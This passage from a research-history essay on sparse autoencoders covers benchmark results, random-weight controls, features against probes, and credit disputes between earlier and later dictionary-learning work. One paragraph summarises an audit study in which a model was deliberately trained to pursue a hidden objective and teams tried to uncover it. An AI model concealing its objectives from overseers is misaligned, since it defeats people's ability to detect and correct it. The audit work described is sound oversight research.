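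Karvonen and his co-authors trained over 500 autoencoders for each game on the residual stream after the sixth of eight layers. For chess, they checked 768 facts about the board, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares. For their coverage score, they found the single feature that best detects each fact and averaged the F1 scores of these features. For their reconstruction score, they took all features that were at least 95% precise for some fact in 1,000 games and measured how well those features together recovered the board in 1,000 new games.

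Suppose a knight is on f3 in 100 positions. One feature is active in 40 of them, another in 45 of the others, and neither is active in any other position. The better feature has an F1 of 0.62 on its own, but the two together have 0.92. A dictionary can therefore describe the board well even if it splits "knight on f3" into several more specific features.

| Best score | Autoencoder, random-weight model | Autoencoder, trained model | Linear probe |
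|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

This was some of the best evidence in 2024 that sparse autoencoders find structure a model has learned, because the same method found almost none in a model with random weights. It supports the 2023 papers more than the 2021 one, which had no random-weight control. The coverage scores also show the method's limits. The probes found nearly all the facts in the hidden states, but the typical fact had no single feature that matched it well.

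Karvonen later led the work on SAEBench, which tests autoencoders on ordinary language models. Other researchers returned to artificial data, whose correct features are all known, unlike those of an ordinary language model.

### More features than the early toy tests

In the 2022 experiment by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, an autoencoder recovered 512 artificial features from 256 dimensions almost completely. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made the problem much harder by putting 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four recent kinds of autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, and counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with any learned direction was above 0.8.

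When all features were equally common, the top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. The other three autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK, which sets the number of active features for a whole batch rather than for each vector, recovered 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much more common than others, as in language, all four autoencoders explained 71% of the variance. The top-k autoencoder then recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

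The experiment did not include the plain ReLU autoencoder of 2023, so it does not show how many features that design would have missed. It does weaken one inference from the 2023 papers, that a dictionary that reconstructs activations well has probably found the features behind them. Yun and colleagues did not make this inference, since they reported no reconstruction error. They also gave rare words extra weight in training, which may have reduced the bias towards common features, but this would not have helped with rare concepts expressed in common words.

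### Transformers with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made the most direct challenge to automated interpretability scores in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (an earlier version had the broader title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*). They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They also tested the models as they were before training. As a control, they fed the trained models fresh random noise in place of each token's starting vector.

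A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder. It then received passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest model studied, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped across the layers, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest model studied, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

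A transformer with random weights can produce describable features because its input already has structure. Suppose a token's starting vector is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, where D holds the directions and z is the sparse code. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but not the sparse code, so an autoencoder may still find the code. A transformer also contains non-linear steps, but in toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, a small random network with such steps seemed to preserve or even increase sparse structure.

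They then used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The entropy is 0 if all the activation falls on one token, such as "hospital", and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if features in later layers depend more on context. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise, because many features responded to only one or a few tokens.

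An untrained network can therefore produce a clean list of top-activating examples. If a feature responds to one word, its strongest examples will all contain that word, and a person or a language model can easily name it. Some of the word-level factors in the 2021 BERT dictionary might not depend on training, especially the "light" factor, whose examples mix several meanings of the word. The unit-conversion factor is harder to explain this way, because its top examples did not fit the pattern until layer 8. Running the 2021 method on a BERT with random weights would show which factors depend on training.

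Heap and colleagues' finding casts less doubt on the original 2023 experiments, which used small models, than on later uses of the same scores on larger models. Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference between trained and shuffled weights. Heap and colleagues consider that result consistent with their own, because the gap they found was also wider in small models.

The board-game results seem to contradict those of Heap and colleagues, because the random model scored far below the trained one on board games. Heap and colleagues reply that words for particular concepts are rare, so text is already sparse in a way that corresponds to meaning, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. Karvonen and his co-authors also tested whether features matched particular facts about the board, while Heap and colleagues tested only whether a description of a feature predicted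 its activations. A feature for the move "e4", for example, would be easy to describe but would contribute little to reconstructing the board.

Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score cannot establish that the features reflect learned computation. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained transformers than in random ones.

### Dictionaries with nearly random directions

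Korznikov and colleagues randomised part of the autoencoder and left the language model intact. They worked mainly on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with dictionaries of 73,728 features. In one version, they fixed the dictionary directions at their random starting values and trained only the encoder. In a "soft-frozen" version, they also trained the directions but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

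| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classifying text from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last measure comes from RAVEL, a test in which researchers might replace some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model's output then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

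Despite its name, the soft-frozen dictionary leaves a good deal of room for learning. A direction can satisfy the limit and still have a learned component 0.6 times its length, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The fully frozen directions are a cleaner test, and they did clearly worse than the trained autoencoder on two measures. They explained 58% of the variance, and their editing scores were 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained autoencoder. On text classification, however, both scored 0.70 at one sparsity level.

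Korznikov and colleagues suggest that in a dictionary with tens of thousands of features, some will match any given concept by chance. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues compared their features with random directions that had no trained encoder to determine when each should be active. Some of the advantage they measured may therefore have come from the encoder rather than the directions. The fall in the editing scores still suggests that learned directions matter when researchers change the model, so the causal experiments of 2023 are more informative than the interpretability scores alone.

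### Features against probes

When labelled examples exist, linear probes and other supervised methods often beat autoencoder features at detecting concepts and steering models, according to the survey by Barez and colleagues. The survey bases this conclusion partly on *AxBench* (2025), in which simple baselines did better than sparse autoencoders at both tasks.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly found that ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than probes built on autoencoder features, particularly when the prompts differed from the training data. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

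One reason for the gap is feature absorption. A dictionary may contain one feature for words that start with "s" and another for the word "short". If the "short" feature's direction already includes some of the "starts with s" direction, the sparsity penalty favours using it alone. The general feature is then inactive on "short", and anyone using it to detect words that start with "s" would miss that word. A probe has no sparsity penalty to cause this error. The Arabic feature found by Bricken and colleagues is similarly inactive on the prefix "al-", although they did not test whether absorption was the cause.

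For "left", Yun and colleagues compared one factor with two taggers, but not with a probe trained on the whole hidden state at layer 4. Later studies suggest that such a probe would have been the strongest competitor.

Two other findings in the survey weaken particular claims from 2023. Autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts often share fewer than half of their features, although frequent features with a clear meaning tend to recur. The features that Bricken and colleagues matched across two transformers may therefore be more stable than most. Liu and Han (2026) found that independent component analysis can perform about as well as sparse autoencoders. They attribute its earlier poor results to implementations that did not suit neural network activations, so the advantage that Cunningham and colleagues measured for sparse autoencoders may be partly due to the software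 they used.

Results on steering are not settled. A response to *AxBench* argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines after all. The case for dictionaries is stronger when researchers do not know what to look for, as Yun and colleagues argued in 2021. Barez and colleagues still prefer autoencoders for exploratory work.

The best-known practical example is a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the objective. Three teams found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour and searches of the training data. The features helped people find something they had no labels for, but the teams combined several methods, so their success does not show how much the autoencoders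 contributed.

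## Who cited whom, and the argument over rediscovery

The 2023 papers on sparse autoencoders for language models cited the BERT dictionary of Yun, Chen, Olshausen and LeCun, but the 2022 work that prompted them did not. Critics have accused safety-oriented interpretability research in general of rediscovering older work under new names, and this criticism applies more to the 2022 work than to the 2023 papers.

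### The citation record

*Toy Models of Superposition*, the September 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, recommended dictionary learning as a way to find features in superposition, but its 57 references include neither the 2021 BERT dictionary nor the word-vector dictionaries of Faruqui, Arora and Zhang. They do include Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper on overcomplete sparse coding and a 2019 paper by Olshausen, Chen and three colleagues on storing several neural networks in one set of weights.

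Sharkey, Braun and Millidge also mentioned no earlier dictionary for word vectors or transformers in the interim report they wrote at Conjecture three months later. They credited sparse coding to Olshausen and Field's 1996 paper and two papers from the early 2000s, and cited a textbook proof that penalising the sum of the weights can recover the true features.

The 2021 paper was first cited in this line of research in September 2023, when Cunningham and colleagues wrote in their introduction that they were building on the Conjecture report and that their approach was "also similar to Yun et al. (2021)". A few weeks later, Bricken and colleagues gave a fuller history, from the word-vector studies, including the one by Zhang, Chen and Olshausen, to the BERT dictionary, which they described as undercomplete (having fewer directions than the vectors have dimensions). They then named their own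 *Toy Models* paper as the motivation for Cunningham's project. Their basic equation expresses a vector as a weighted sum of feature directions, and they wrote that "this decomposition is not new".

In 2024 Templeton and colleagues credited the modern notion of superposition to Arora and his co-authors and to Gabriel Goh. Elhage and colleagues had not cited either's papers on the subject in 2022. Templeton and colleagues also described the 2021 dictionary as non-overcomplete, and said that many of the early dictionary papers had anticipated current thinking on superposition, often in different language.

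Some of this credit is inaccurate. Bricken and colleagues wrote that Sharkey's team had studied a one-layer transformer, but the model had six layers. Templeton and colleagues listed Yun and colleagues among the groups that had trained sparse autoencoders, although the 2021 method has no encoder and solves for each code with FISTA. The second error gives the 2021 paper too much credit, so it is hardly evidence that Anthropic's researchers were trying to play down earlier work.

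### Connections between the researchers

Both research groups of 2023 drew on the Conjecture report, and Anthropic also had a personal link to it through Trenton Bricken, whom Sharkey, Braun and Millidge thanked for comments on a draft. They also cited a 2022 paper of his indicating that denoising autoencoders, which learn to remove noise added to their inputs, develop sparse features. They tried this method on their artificial data and found that it also recovered the true directions, but the results were very slightly worse than with a sparsity penalty, and the right amount of noise was harder to find.

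By June 2023 Bricken had replicated Conjecture's result on artificial data, according to *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. Four months later he was the first author of Anthropic's paper. Bricken and colleagues wrote that Sharkey's team deserved credit for focusing on dictionary learning, especially sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic had been exploring as one of several approaches. In a later retrospective on the Conjecture report, Sharkey described the two 2023 papers as parallel projects that used the report's method or a slight modification of it.

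It is less clear how much the report influenced Anthropic's choice of method. Anthropic had listed dictionary learning as an option before the report appeared, and its researchers tried several classical algorithms before settling on an autoencoder, so they might have arrived at the same design without the report. Sharkey himself estimated that it had probably brought forward research on superposition by 0.1 to 4 months.

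Hoagy Cunningham, first author of the Pythia preprint, later co-wrote the 2024 Anthropic paper by Templeton and colleagues. The BERT dictionary paper shares none of its four authors with *Toy Models*, the Conjecture report or the later papers by Cunningham, Bricken and Templeton.

Word vectors are another possible link. In *Word Equations* (2020), Adly Templeton, then at Williams College, used FISTA to write each word's vector as a sparse sum of other words' vectors. The dictionary contained 3,000 common nouns, verbs and adjectives, plus 11 grammatical directions such as the average of all nouns. Each direction therefore had a name from the start, whereas researchers have to work out what a learned direction means. For example, "carbon" was 0.79 times "nitrogen" plus 0.3 times "fossil", 0.13 times "wood" and smaller amounts of other words, with corrections for grammar and capitalisation.

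Using sparse codes with about 127 non-zero entries per word, a simple classifier classified the sentiment of film reviews with 87.5% accuracy, compared with 85.4% using the original word vectors. But accuracy on word analogies fell from 88% to 50%. Templeton compared the method with the learned dictionaries of Faruqui and Zhang, and noted that Zhang and colleagues had needed to group their factors because many were near-duplicates.

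*Word Equations* is probably by the Adly Templeton who was the second-named author of Anthropic's 2023 paper and the first-named author of its 2024 paper. The name is uncommon and the subjects are closely related, but the papers do not confirm that the two Templetons are the same person. If they are, a leading contributor at Anthropic knew the word-vector work of Chen and Olshausen three years before the company published its first sparse autoencoder. This would not show that Templeton knew the BERT dictionary, which came out a year after *Word Equations*. Neither Anthropic paper mentions *Word Equations* in its account of earlier dictionary learning. If the Templetons are the same person, the team left out a member's own paper, so a missing citation is weak evidence that researchers had not read a work.

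### The case for rediscovery

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023) that safety-oriented interpretability researchers had renamed or rediscovered existing work. He began this series of forum posts in February, so he was not responding to that autumn's sparse autoencoder papers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe made a related criticism in *Mechanistic?* (2024). They examined the different meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" and the division between the community that uses this name and the older field of language model interpretability.

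The early history of sparse autoencoders gives this view some good evidence. At the end of 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had recovered artificial features but could not tell whether their method was finding anything real in a language model. Yun and colleagues had published a dictionary for a real transformer 21 months earlier. Their code was available to try on other models, and readers could look up examples for hundreds of the dictionary's factors online. Those examples would not have proved that the factors were BERT's true features, but they would have been a reason to expect sparse, interpretable directions in a transformer.

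The 2021 paper could also have helped with a practical problem. The Conjecture team divided the sparsity penalty by the number of dictionary entries, which Sharkey later called "pretty silly" because it made the right settings harder to find. Yun and colleagues had not divided the penalty this way, and neither had Zhang and colleagues in 2019.

Another example is shrinkage, the tendency of the penalty to make weights too small. In his retrospective, Sharkey listed it among the unsolved problems with sparse autoencoders. One reader replied that they had thought this kind of penalty was exactly right for sparse reconstruction until they worked out a simple case. Statisticians had known about shrinkage for decades, and in 2024 Templeton and colleagues described it as well known.

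New terminology may have made some of the older work harder to find. Yun and colleagues wrote about factors of contextualized word embeddings, while later researchers wrote about features in the residual stream. But terminology cannot be the whole explanation, because the subtitle of Yun and colleagues' 2021 paper includes "linear superposition". A search for transformers and superposition would have had a good chance of finding it.

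These examples show that researchers in 2022 and 2023 had to learn some things that others already knew. How much time they lost is uncertain. Training a dictionary on a new model would have taken a lot of experimentation anyway, and the 2021 paper does not explain how to choose the penalty or the dictionary's size.

### The case for the later researchers

It would be hard to describe the 2023 work as an attempt to take credit for someone else's idea. Researchers do not have to find every precedent before they publish an interim report, and both 2023 papers cited the BERT dictionary. Cunningham and colleagues did so on the second page. By 2024, Templeton and colleagues were citing Yun and colleagues alongside the two 2023 papers as evidence that dictionary learning works on transformers.

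Elhage and colleagues also said in 2022 that superposition was not a new idea, and they were open about the mathematics they borrowed. For example, they used a 2010 theorem by Khanh Do Ba, Piotr Indyk, Eric Price and David Woodruff to limit how many features a network could store and still recover. If at most k of n features are active at once, the number of dimensions has to be at least of the order of

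k log(n/k)

A theorem from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse data from a few measurements, implies that a network can represent 10,000 features in about 69 dimensions if only 10 are active at a time. This estimate uses natural logarithms and ignores constant factors. Without superposition, the network would need 10,000 dimensions. Applying the theorem to neural networks gave researchers a reason that Yun and colleagues had not offered for looking for overcomplete dictionaries.

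Bricken and colleagues also had an answer to the charge that superposition was just a new name for disentanglement, the old machine learning problem of finding separate factors behind data, such as the shape and colour of an object. The two fields' methods overlap, but disentanglement usually looks for as many factors as a representation has dimensions, while the superposition hypothesis implies that there are more. Bricken and colleagues also argued that forcing a network to give each dimension one meaning would usually harm its performance, because it would have to discard many features.

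Anthropic also invited outside researchers to check its work before publication. People at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated parts of *Toy Models*, and Neel Nanda replicated the core results of the 2023 paper on an open one-layer model. Nanda also released two trained autoencoders and a tutorial, and Bricken and colleagues published his summary of the replication alongside their results. He reported that more than half of his features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and that nearly all of these had almost the same encoder direction, which he could not interpret.

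The best case for the later researchers is therefore that they turned a method with scattered uses into a shared research programme, and credited the earlier work once they knew of it. "Rediscovery" fairly describes the 2022 work if Sharkey's team did not know about the BERT dictionary, which their report suggests but does not prove. The term fits the 2023 papers poorly, because they were plainly written with knowledge of that dictionary.

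Yun, Chen, Olshausen and LeCun do not appear to have disputed priority in public, though this does not show that they were satisfied with the credit they received. They revised their preprint in April 2023, five months before the Pythia paper came out, so the revision cannot be read as a response to it.

### Why the 2021 paper had little immediate following

Few researchers seem to have built directly on the BERT dictionary before 2023. The later researchers did not explain why they had overlooked it, so the possible reasons are inferred from what they published and where they published it.

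One possible reason is that the papers had different readers. Yun and colleagues published at DeeLIO, a workshop for researchers in natural language processing, while many people working on AI safety followed the forums and Anthropic's website. Readership probably mattered more than the type of venue. Workshops usually attract less attention than main conferences, but the later work did not start at main conferences either. The Conjecture report was a forum post, Anthropic published its paper on its own website, and Cunningham and colleagues presented theirs as a workshop poster at NeurIPS in 2023 before it appeared at the main ICLR conference in 2024.

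The Conjecture report drew much more follow-up work than the earlier paper by Yun and colleagues. Between 30 April and 23 September 2023, forum users published at least nine posts on sparse coding that linked to the report. Some replicated its results and others extended them to new models. In his retrospective, Sharkey wrote that Cunningham's team and Anthropic's had used the report to explore complementary directions in parallel. He thought their work partly vindicated Conjecture's policy of publishing quick, rough results. Yun and colleagues had released code and an online collection of factors, which should have made follow-up work easier, but they had no comparable group of readers looking for a next experiment.

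The paper's framing may also have limited its audience. Its title described a method of visualisation, and its main comparison was with probing. A reader could have seen it as a good way to look inside BERT without seeing a reason to train larger dictionaries or change a model's behaviour. After *Toy Models*, the same kind of dictionary became a possible solution to a problem that many safety researchers considered urgent.

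The choice of model was another obstacle. By 2023, safety researchers were mostly interested in GPT-style models, which generate text. credwood, the programmer who adapted the 2021 code for such models, lacked the computing resources to train dictionaries for them, and also questioned whether the method for finding the tokens behind an activation would suit them. That method replaces words with a placeholder, and BERT, unlike GPT models, had learned to deal with missing words during training.

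credwood's essay shows that someone who followed Anthropic's research could find the 2021 paper. It called the BERT dictionary the most promising work in the area and said that Anthropic had the resources to apply similar techniques to much larger models. The essay probably dates from the middle of 2023. credwood wrote that Anthropic had been hinting at this research for the past year but had published results only on toy models, which stopped being true on 4 October 2023. The essay also mentions the Pythia models, whose developers described them in a paper that April.

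If this date is right, credwood had missed earlier work too. The essay discusses Anthropic and Yun but not the Conjecture report by Sharkey's team, which had been public since December 2022 and had applied a sparse autoencoder to a small GPT-style model. Sharkey's team had cited Anthropic but not Yun, so each community had missed work from the other.

Confusion about credit also arose within the forum community. One person reviewing the Conjecture report got the order of the papers wrong, apparently describing the report as a reproduction of Anthropic's results, which came out ten months later. The reviewer corrected this after a reply pointed out the dates. By then Anthropic was much better known than Conjecture for this work, which may also have led readers to assume that dictionary learning on transformers began at Anthropic.
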